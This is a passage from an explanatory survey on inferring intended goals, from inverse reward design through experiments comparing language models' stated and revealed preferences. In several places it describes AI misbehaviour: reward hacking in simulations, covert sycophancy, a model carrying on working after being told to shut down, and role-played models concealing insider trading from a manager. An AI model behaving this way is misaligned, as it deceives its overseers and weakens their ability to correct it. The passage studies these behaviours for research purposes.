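- Draw a limited sample of proxies, solve the planning problem for each, and sum over those. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself in the sum.
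- Replace the sum over proxies with a sum over possible routes, raised to the power β. The robot in effect pretends that the designer gave it β demonstrations of the proxy's training behaviour, and runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them. The more it trusts her, the more demonstrations it pretends to have.

### The lava example

In their main example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer doesn't think of lava, and there is none on the training map.

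Suppose that, before the robot reads the proxy, the true weight of a lava cell is equally likely to be 0 or −10. No route in training crosses lava, so every training behaviour has the same value under both weights. The two weights therefore remain equally likely after the robot reads the proxy, even if the proxy sets the weight of lava to 0.

The robot now finds a shortcut that crosses two lava cells and saves 3 steps, worth 1 each. If lava is harmless, the shortcut is worth 3. If each lava cell subtracts 10, the shortcut is worth 3 − 20 = −17. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is −7, so the robot should go around. It should take the shortcut only if the probability that lava is harmful is below 15%.

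If the robot can ask the designer first, it has a 50% chance of learning that lava is harmless and gaining 3. Otherwise it goes around the lava and gains nothing. Asking therefore gains it 1.5 on average, so it should ask if doing so loses it less than 1.5.

The average works here because neither candidate makes lava attractive. If the possible weights were −10 and +10, the average would be 0 and the robot would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores uncertainty about the weights. Their robot instead samples candidate rewards and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. It would value the shortcut at −17 and go round, but it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason.

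Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. If the robot measures every option relative to one fixed option, it will choose that one unless another is better under every candidate reward. Of the reference points tested, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best. It makes the robot prefer routes like those the designer has seen, which is reasonable as long as such routes still exist.

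### The 2017 experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often a robot using their method ran into lava, and compared it with a robot that took the proxy literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. Another version imitated *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Two sensors agreed on every cell in training, but in the tests one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot went to the lava cells, while the inferring robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, the inferring robot entered lava less often.

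A later experiment replaced the lava indicator with 50 raw measurements per cell. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, the robot that inferred the designer's goal still largely avoided lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as target.

These were simulations with artificial proxies and no human designers. They show that the calculation can produce sensible caution on small maps, but not that real designers make the kind of mistakes it assumes.

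### Asking the author for more

A designer usually stops revising a reward once the robot behaves well, so the reward can omit a preference whose absence hasn't yet caused a mistake. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy her cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights because the missing penalty never led the program to pick the wrong flight.

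One remedy is to ask Alice to choose between two imperfect rewards, one that would buy the $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. The program selects the questions with the highest expected information gain, meaning those whose answers it can't predict but Alice could give confidently if she knew what she wanted. It can also fix most of the reward's weights and let her adjust a few with sliders.

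In simulations, asking questions with few options generalised better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Larger sets of options were more informative at first, but couldn't reveal the designer's preferences among inferior flights. All the answers came from simulated designers, who were assumed to compare long lists as accurately as short ones.

Comparing proxies works when the training situations contain everything that matters but the designer's final choice reveals too little about what the designer wants. It doesn't help with lava if the training maps have none, because two proxies that differ only on lava produce the same behaviour there. The designer would have to see a map with lava or answer a direct question about it.

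Another option is to let the author write a separate reward for each situation. Suppose avoiding a soft patch takes 2 extra steps on one floor plan, and the weights the manager sets for that plan make the robot avoid it. On another plan, avoiding the patch takes 6 extra steps, and the weights he sets send the robot across it. If he chose well both times, he considers crossing the patch about as bad as taking between 2 and 6 extra steps, even if the two sets of weights differ.

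Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, combine such rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. They tested this on 30 people with grid maps and 60 people with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each situation took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the situations at once. The inferred rewards also had 69.8% less *regret* in new situations, meaning the robot lost less of the true reward through bad choices.

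This approach helped most when each map contained three or four of the five relevant kinds of terrain. With all five on every map, each small task was as hard as the big one, and with only two, both approaches were easy. The participants, recruited from an online work platform, could see the path they were supposed to produce, so the study tested whether people can find weights for a known behaviour, not whether they know which behaviour they want.

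### Any feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same reasoning to almost anything a person does in response to a robot. The investigator identifies the set C of options that the person was choosing from, and a *grounding function* ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / the sum of the same expression over all options in C

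| What the person does | Options | Behaviour that the option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | The two behaviours | The one she picks |
| Demonstrates a task | Everything she could have demonstrated | The demonstration |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | The instructions she could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |
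| Writes a proxy reward | The rewards she could have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |

The objectives a person could have written matter as much as the one they chose. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still all day, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. Similarly, the manager's rule about aisle A is evidence that he didn't want the robot to keep every aisle clear, provided he could have written that instead.

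The robot combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that each piece is independent of the others once the true reward is known. The assumption fails if, for example, a manager copies last year's list without reading it, because the copy isn't a second piece of evidence.

The scheme can also help a robot decide what kind of feedback to ask for. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful for fine-tuning. They add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is itself evidence. If the manager hits the off switch when he could have nudged the robot aside, he probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

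The main risk is that the robot will be wrong about which options the manager had, because it usually has to guess them. If the manager doesn't know there is an off switch, his failure to press it is not a sign of approval.

### Combining instructions with actions

An instruction is often clear only to someone who can see what the speaker is doing. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, use both kinds of evidence in a system called CLIPS. It assumes that the person has a goal g and has worked out a joint plan π for herself and the assistant. She carries out her part of the plan and sometimes describes a bit of it aloud. The system computes

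P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g) P(π | g) × the product over time of P(her words | π) P(her action | π)

A language model estimates how likely a person's words would be if she were describing a given part of the plan. The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, given what it has inferred about her goal.

The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. If the assistant treated them as part of the person's plan, it might notice that it had been standing still and conclude that she didn't need help.

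The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems from a cooperative version of the gem game and on 25 household problems. In one gem problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS infers from her movements which one she needs. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In a household problem, she puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", so she presumably wants three of each.

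| Average probability given to the true goal | Gem game | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | not tested |
| GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images | 0.29 | not tested |

A perfect score was impossible because some problems fitted several goals equally well. CLIPS's answers about goals correlated at 0.93 with the average answers of 100 human raters.

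The gain from combining words and actions is convincing because the comparison systems used the same method with one kind of evidence removed. The comparison with GPT-4V is now only of historical interest. The system had a fairly easy task, since it could check every possible goal (four gems, or 6 to 12 household tasks), and the person it helped was a simulation that followed a joint plan, as the system assumed. The system couldn't ask questions, and Tan and colleagues suggest adding that ability next.

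### Requests to language-model agents

People now give written objectives to language-model agents, which can search the web, edit files and run commands. These objectives are usually short and omit a lot. How the agent should handle the omissions depends on where the missing information is.

An agent can sometimes find what a written objective leaves out by checking its surroundings. If someone asks an agent to book "the usual room", her calendar may show which room she means. *ACCORD* (2026) uses the environment to work out what such requests mean. It describes agents that, without this information, fall back on habits from training and invent details of a command that they could have looked up.

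If only the user has the information, the agent has to decide whether to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from a full description of a task, hides some details, and writes a short request from the rest. The agent can ask questions such as "Is the car red?" before it writes down what it thinks the user wants. Its score is the share of the hidden details' total value that it recovers. If the hidden details are worth 3 and 2 and it finds out only the first, it scores 60%.

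This set-up provides a known right answer, but it also assumes that one exists. Like Dennett's customer with his baked beans, a real user may have no view about the colour of the car until somebody asks.

An agent can also avoid choosing a single interpretation. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) instructs a model to list up to five interpretations of an ambiguous question and answer each one. This suits questions, but an agent about to delete a database can't act on five interpretations at once.

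Investigators benefit from recording how an agent responds to a gap in its instructions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. If the agent states its assumption, the user can at least correct it.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a 2026 benchmark, tests how agents act on unclear instructions while maintaining software systems. Its 69 groups of tasks are based on real incidents. The benchmark varies how clearly the instruction states the intention, how precisely it identifies the target, and how far damage could spread, while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. In tests of five agent set-ups, unclear targets were the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing, and cues about possible damage had only a weak effect. This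 is worrying because an agent that reasoned as in the lava example would become more careful as the possible loss grew.

### Whether the goal can be a reward at all

Inverse reward design assumes that a reward function can express what the author wants. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of events, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest event can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

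- Completeness: for any two options, the author prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B is between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same event t to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that event.

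The value of a history that starts with t and continues with h is then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The first four conditions are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty. Goals that meet only these four still correspond to a kind of reward, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

The goal of getting the trucks out on time is easy to express as a reward for each on-time departure. The histories can consist of what the author observes, so the goal can be expressed this way even if the robot never sees the trucks leave. But a robot trying to infer the goal will have trouble if none of its features relates to trucks.

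Limits on averages are harder to express as rewards. Suppose the manager wants the robot to move as many pallets as possible while averaging no more than one breakage a day. Plan A moves 5 pallets a day with one breakage, and plan B moves 10 with two. He prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the robot follows its plan or stays off. The robot then averages 2.5 pallets and half a breakage a day under A, and 5 pallets and one breakage under B. Both plans are now within the limit, so he prefers B. Adding the same coin toss to both plans has reversed his preference, which violates independence, so no reward of the required kind can express his goal.

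A desire for steady results violates temporal indifference. If someone wants the same number of pallets moved every day, they will want fewer moved in the afternoon after a busy morning, so the value of moving another pallet depends on what happened earlier. A simple remedy here is to include the morning's count in the description of the current state.

An investigator can check for such goals by looking for words like "never", "at most" and "on average" in an objective, and asking the author what she would give up to keep to the limit. If she says she would give up only so much, a penalty may be enough. If she says nothing else could make up for breaking it, the candidates should include goals with hard limits.

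### How people actually write rewards

The other assumption is that authors choose rewards that work in the situations they consider. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives some support to this. In all eight publications whose authors described their process, they had chosen a reward, trained the system, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied with the result. A reward chosen this way probably produces behaviour in training that its author likes.

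Designing a reward by trial and error can fit it too closely to one set-up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this when they observed experts writing rewards. They confirmed in separate computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. An investigator who computes φ̃ with a different algorithm may therefore get behaviour that the author never saw and wouldn't have accepted. The original set-up can be difficult to reconstruct, because only one of ten papers on autonomous driving fully reported the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a run.

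The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each state, while the learning algorithm maximises total reward. Suppose the manager gives the robot 1 point for every minute that aisle A is clear and 50 for finishing by 18:00, because he thinks finishing on time is far more important than any one minute. The robot will miss the deadline whenever doing so keeps the aisle clear for at least 51 more minutes. Taken literally, his numbers would misrepresent his priorities. Inverse reward design can handle this mistake if he saw the resulting behaviour and corrected the numbers, but not if he never checked how the robot behaved.

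By 2026, language models were writing many of the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several reward functions, trains a simulated robot on each, and revises the best one. Some systems choose the best by a benchmark's own score, and others by having a model judge images of the robot at work.

The highest scores didn't always mean good behaviour. Of 67 trained policies for human-shaped robots, 9 reached at least 75% of the benchmark's score, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. In a simulated care task, a robot that was supposed to scratch an itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two of the researchers rated the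 behaviour, and nobody else did, but few people would dispute these cases.

When a system selects a reward, the reward is evidence of the criterion the system used. If the criterion was a benchmark score, that score is a proxy too, and the investigator has to ask what the benchmark's author wanted. If a model judged images, the reward is evidence of what looks right in images, which don't show, for example, how hard a robot is pressing.

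It helps to know how the author decided that a reward was good enough. A more direct check, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), is to compare a person's preferences between sets of behaviours with those the reward implies. If the two differ, the reward doesn't match what she wants, unless she misreported her preferences.

### Signs that the inference has failed

The most serious failure happens when the true goal isn't among the candidates. If a robot describes terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three will express "avoid lava". In one of the tests by Mindermann and colleagues, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the program considered only simple weighted sums. It assigned nearly all the probability to one answer and still chose badly in new situations.

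The investigator can check for this by describing new situations to the author, asking what she would want, and comparing her answers with the predictions. If her answers still differ from the predictions after the program has become certain, the investigator should add new features or new kinds of goal.

An overcautious agent fails more visibly. It stays where it is, keeps to routes it knows from training, or asks about every new object. Planning for the worst case makes this likely because the plan then depends on the most extreme candidate. If the possible weights for an unfamiliar surface go down to −1,000, the robot won't cross one cell of it, even a puddle, to save 999 steps. The investigator can narrow the range, or find which unknown feature blocks the most options and ask the author about it. Where mistakes do little harm, it makes sense to plan for the average instead.

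Both kinds of failure can also come from a wrong record of what the author considered. If the manager tested the robot on wet floors and was happy with the result, but nobody recorded this, the robot will avoid every wet floor as a possible hazard. If the record includes situations he never looked at, the robot will follow his rule in those situations too, which is more dangerous and harder to notice.

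Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designer's errors as random, so systematic errors can mislead their method, just as they mislead inference from behaviour. A manager who always forgets the night shift will leave it out of every rule he writes, so more rules from him won't reveal the omission, but rules from the night guard might.

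## Comparing what language models say they want with what they do

Language models get objectives from developers, who train them on text and then reward some kinds of answer, and from companies and users, who give them instructions. The models will also describe their own preferences if asked. None of this establishes which goals, if any, guide a model's behaviour, and there is no definitive list of a model's goals to check a conclusion against.

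Investigators therefore borrow a distinction from economics. A model's *stated preferences* are what it says it prefers, and its *revealed preferences* are what its choices show. A full comparison has four steps.

1. Ask the model to compare many pairs of options, and work out the ranking that best fits its answers.
2. Give it choices that have consequences, such as having to do the task it picks.
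3. Compare the results, and check whether the model's account of itself predicts its behaviour any better than a general account of AI systems would.
4. Change the model's written reasoning or its internal state, and see which of these changes what it does.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models endorse in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and treats the decisions as revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these decisions are still hypothetical. A model told that it controls a runaway trolley probably doesn't believe anyone is on the track, so its answer is just another stated preference.

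### Fitting utilities to stated choices

Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They then looked for a utility u for each outcome that would account for the choices. In a simplified version of their model,

P(i chosen over j) = Φ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

where Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the difference into a probability. Two outcomes with equal utility each get chosen half the time, and a difference of 1 raises the probability of choosing the better one to 84%. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of utilities would fit its answers well.

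Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models had some preferences that no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. These preferences would be alarming if they worked as goals, but a preference that predicts a model's answers to questions may not affect anything else the model does.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted utilities in the same way, and these correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language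 models judged the entries without seeing the prompts.

Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice the difference.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a special effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
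| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, or no prize | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they had said they preferred, since 51.2% is within the range expected by chance. This may be because they didn't believe in the sponsor. They did write worse when the prize was a harmful cause, but that doesn't rule this out, because a model can react to a harmful phrase without believing the promise that contains it.

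*Value Leakage* (2026) measured persistence instead of quality. The researchers told models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. They also asked each model to rate how much it would like each recipient to get a donation. The correlation between a model's ratings and its number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

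These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Ackerman. Sending money brings about the preferred outcome directly, whereas a good essay only improves the chance that someone else will bring it about. A preference may therefore affect how a model carries out an action without giving it a reason to work harder at something unrelated. The model's ratings and payments could also be correlated because they have a common cause, such as training that makes it wary of controversial recipients.

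### Choices the model has to carry out

Wang and colleagues gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten companies. For each pair, the model named its choice on the first line of its answer and then had to do that task.

In one experiment, models chose between two tasks of the same kind, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The creative tasks served as a control, because a model that simply preferred to write less would choose the short version of those too. When output length was the same, the models generally chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

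In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers wrote the rest by letting models write about anything and working out what question would have led to each text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to the other kinds. They mostly invite reflection on abstract topics, and 84% of the 400 essays the models wrote freely were contemplative. The models' least preferred kinds of question asked for ethical judgements or product recommendations. A typical model would choose its most preferred kind over its least preferred about 97% of the time.

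The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, meaning that the model avoids displeasing people by not answering their questions. They controlled for 14 other features of the questions, but acknowledge that another feature common in these questions could explain the result. An investigator could test this by changing the facts in a question so that the honest answer becomes good news, then checking whether the model still avoids the question.

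Several models strongly tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated this bias separately, but it still affected their measure of consistency, the share of preferences that are circular (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). More capable models had fewer circular preferences between questions (a correlation of −0.67). When the models chose between professional tasks, such as legal or real estate work, there was no clear relation between capability and circular preferences once the researchers excluded the most biased models.

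Economists use real stakes in experiments because people care about money. Here the only stake is which task the model does next, so the method works like an economic experiment only if the model cares about that, which is part of what the method is meant to test. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Their results are good evidence of such dispositions, but weaker evidence that a model has a goal it would make an effort to achieve.

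Forced choices also show only how a model ranks its options. A model that prefers sorting words to converting temperatures may dislike both. *Social Priors* (2026) therefore lets the model decline and sets the utility of declining at zero, so a negative utility means that the model would rather decline the task. It also varies who benefits from the same task, for example a user, the model itself or nobody. If this changes the model's choice, the choice depends on more than the task's content.

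### How well self-reports predict behaviour

Studies disagree about how well language models' stated preferences match their revealed ones. Shen and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues review, found a substantial gap between the values that models state and what they do. But *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) cites Tagliabue and Dung (2025), who found that the topics models said they preferred often predicted their choices in virtual environments, even when those choices were costly.

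Some of this disagreement may come from which answers the experimenters allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares forced choices with choices where the model can stay neutral. If models can be neutral when they state their preferences, weak preferences drop out and the rest match their forced choices much better. If they can also be neutral in the scenarios that test their behaviour, many consistently answer that it depends, and the correlation falls to around zero or below. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model acts against its stated values, or just that it declined to choose.

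An accurate self-report may not show that a model knows anything specific to itself. A model that says it would rather not sort 160 words could be right just because most models would rather not. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests this by asking models about their own behaviour and about capable AI assistants in general. The general answers predicted each model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself did. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, scoring 0.35 on the study's measure of prediction, compared with 0.24 for the model's own answers. Averaging removes some noise, which may account for part of that difference. But each model's answers also fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

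An investigator who takes a self-report as evidence of a model's goals should also ask the model the same question about AI systems in general, and give weight mainly to the differences between the two answers. Training may improve self-reports. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models predicted it better than other models could, but only on relatively simple tasks.

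### Goals and beliefs in a grid world

When a model fails to reach a goal, it may not have been pursuing that goal, or it may have been wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by looking inside gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal workings are open to researchers. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

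The agent's behaviour mostly fitted the goal in its instructions. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 79% on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wrong moves took it closer to the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The stated objective gave no reason to expect this behavior, and an investigator who had watched the model only on grids with locked doors would have concluded that it collected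 keys only to open them.

To find out how the model represented the grid, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but were much less accurate about walls.

Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than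 the decoded one, which suggests that the probes missed some of the model's information about the grid.

### The gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and others took this further with the same model, on a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, analysed 3,194 decisions. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state. The *belief-action gap* is then

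R = the expected value of the best action, given the model's beliefs − the expected value of the action it took

Suppose a model is unsure which of two squares it is on. On the first, to which it gives a 70% probability, going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 0. On the second, to which it gives a 30% probability, the values are reversed. Going left has an expected value of 7 and going right 3, so if the model goes right, its choice is 4 worse than the best one given its beliefs. If it knew where it was, it could always get 10, which is 3 more than the expected value of going left. Okcu and colleagues calculate both differences, because a model can do badly by ignoring what it believes or by not knowing enough.

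They did this both for the action the model chose after reasoning in writing and for the action it chose when they made it answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its apparent beliefs better, even though those beliefs were harder to decode. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the model's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from a clearer picture of the grid. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway.

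The gap is only as reliable as the estimated values, which predicted the model's actions poorly. They correctly predicted 29% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Much of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from errors in estimating what the model valued, and part of the later fall may come from better estimates. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they infer a structure of preferences, not the model's true values. The collisions with walls don't depend on these estimates, but there were only three.

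### Changing the reasoning or the internal state

A model's decoded beliefs and written reasons might not affect what it does, so Okcu and colleagues changed each in turn to see whether the model's behavior changed.

The researchers first gave the model the map from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for that map. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice of action was correct. This always changed the model's choice when the probability of its first choice was below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence had an effect in fewer than 10% of cases.

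Editing the model's internal activity was much less effective. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size did. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning with activity from another decision worked in at most 21% of cases. Arghal and colleagues had similar difficulty and could change the model's actions only by editing every layer of the network at once.

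The written reasoning clearly influences the action, but it may still be a poor record of how the model decides. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning to see which action it would take. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled before that, typically 523 tokens earlier. Changes of preference also rarely followed a corrected belief, since only 14 of 682 came with any change in whether the model's reports about the grid were correct.

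The failed edits don't show that internal states have no effect on actions, since the researchers may have edited the wrong ones. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* describes a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which internal representations of emotions predicted and influenced the model's preferences.

### Mental terms and the evidence for them

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers studying *scheming* often describe models' goals in stronger terms than their evidence supports. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called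 Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs.

One example Summerfield and colleagues discuss is the claim that models often know when someone is evaluating them. The evidence was that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues reply that sorting transcripts is different from knowing one's own situation, just as a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. They also question whether a model can "pretend" to accept a training goal, since pretending seems to require a stable identity. A model can take on many roles, much as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

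They ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs as well as giving striking examples, and to compare conditions that differ only in the suspected cause. They also ask researchers to test a harmless version of the same conflict. Suppose a model is told both to finish its work and to shut down, and it sometimes carries on working. This may look like a desire to survive. But if the model wavers just as much between two instructions about which dessert to recommend, a simpler explanation is that it handles contradictory instructions badly. Before calling something deception, researchers should show that the model had accurate information when it gave out false information.

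Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that scheming would be so dangerous that people should act on weak evidence. They reply that the size of a danger shouldn't affect the assessment of whether it is real, and that exaggerated claims would damage the whole field. Others may object that models sometimes write their schemes down in their reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as suggestive, but note that such text may reflect only part of the process that produces an answer. Later results from Okcu and colleagues give some support to both sides, since the text strongly influenced the model's actions, but the decision usually appeared in the text well after the model's preference had settled.

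A third objection is that a model can scheme while following instructions. They agree that this could do harm, but find it less worrying than a model forming harmful goals unprompted, because people can tell an obedient model what to do.

### When goals and beliefs are both unknown

Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food and safety, but, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, nobody has a comparable list of drives for language models. A model's beliefs are also hard to establish, because a prompt that describes a situation may change what the model believes or may lead it to role-play instead.

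For example, one prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has to reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in this set of tests, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When told it could stop role-playing, it nearly always said it was Gemini. But when another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. In that case, a false statement about its identity might be an honest mistake.

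The recommended control is to vary what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, a dog may whine as though it needs the toilet, then play once it is let out. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just as much when the owner plainly doesn't believe it, the learned habit is the more likely explanation. With language models, investigators also need to check separately how each model interprets a scenario. They may learn more from agents that can act as well as talk, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But an agent's behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations.

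### Whose objective the behaviour shows

Even strong evidence that a model is pursuing an objective may not show where the objective came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes four mistaken inferences and ways to check for them.

| Evidence | What it doesn't establish | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports an earlier decision | That it had already decided by then | Compare with a case where the prompt records the decision |
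| The model gives a false answer | That it favoured that answer | Read the probabilities before the program picks an answer at random |
| The model favours a false answer | That it does so because the answer misleads someone | Change what the listener knows or what the lie would gain |
| The model misleads someone for gain | That the objective is the model's own | Remove or replace the objective in the prompt |

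Shkolnikov tried these checks on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he told them to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE", every run reached the same internal state, so the models could not have chosen a particular number. When he asked for the number later, the models named numbers across the whole range. When the prompt recorded a secret choice, they gave that choice a probability of about 99.9%.

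He also had the models play the role of a trading program that had used inside information. Gemma's preference for hiding this was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This suggests that misleading the manager was part of the reason for their answers, though the effect was much smaller when he worded the question negatively.

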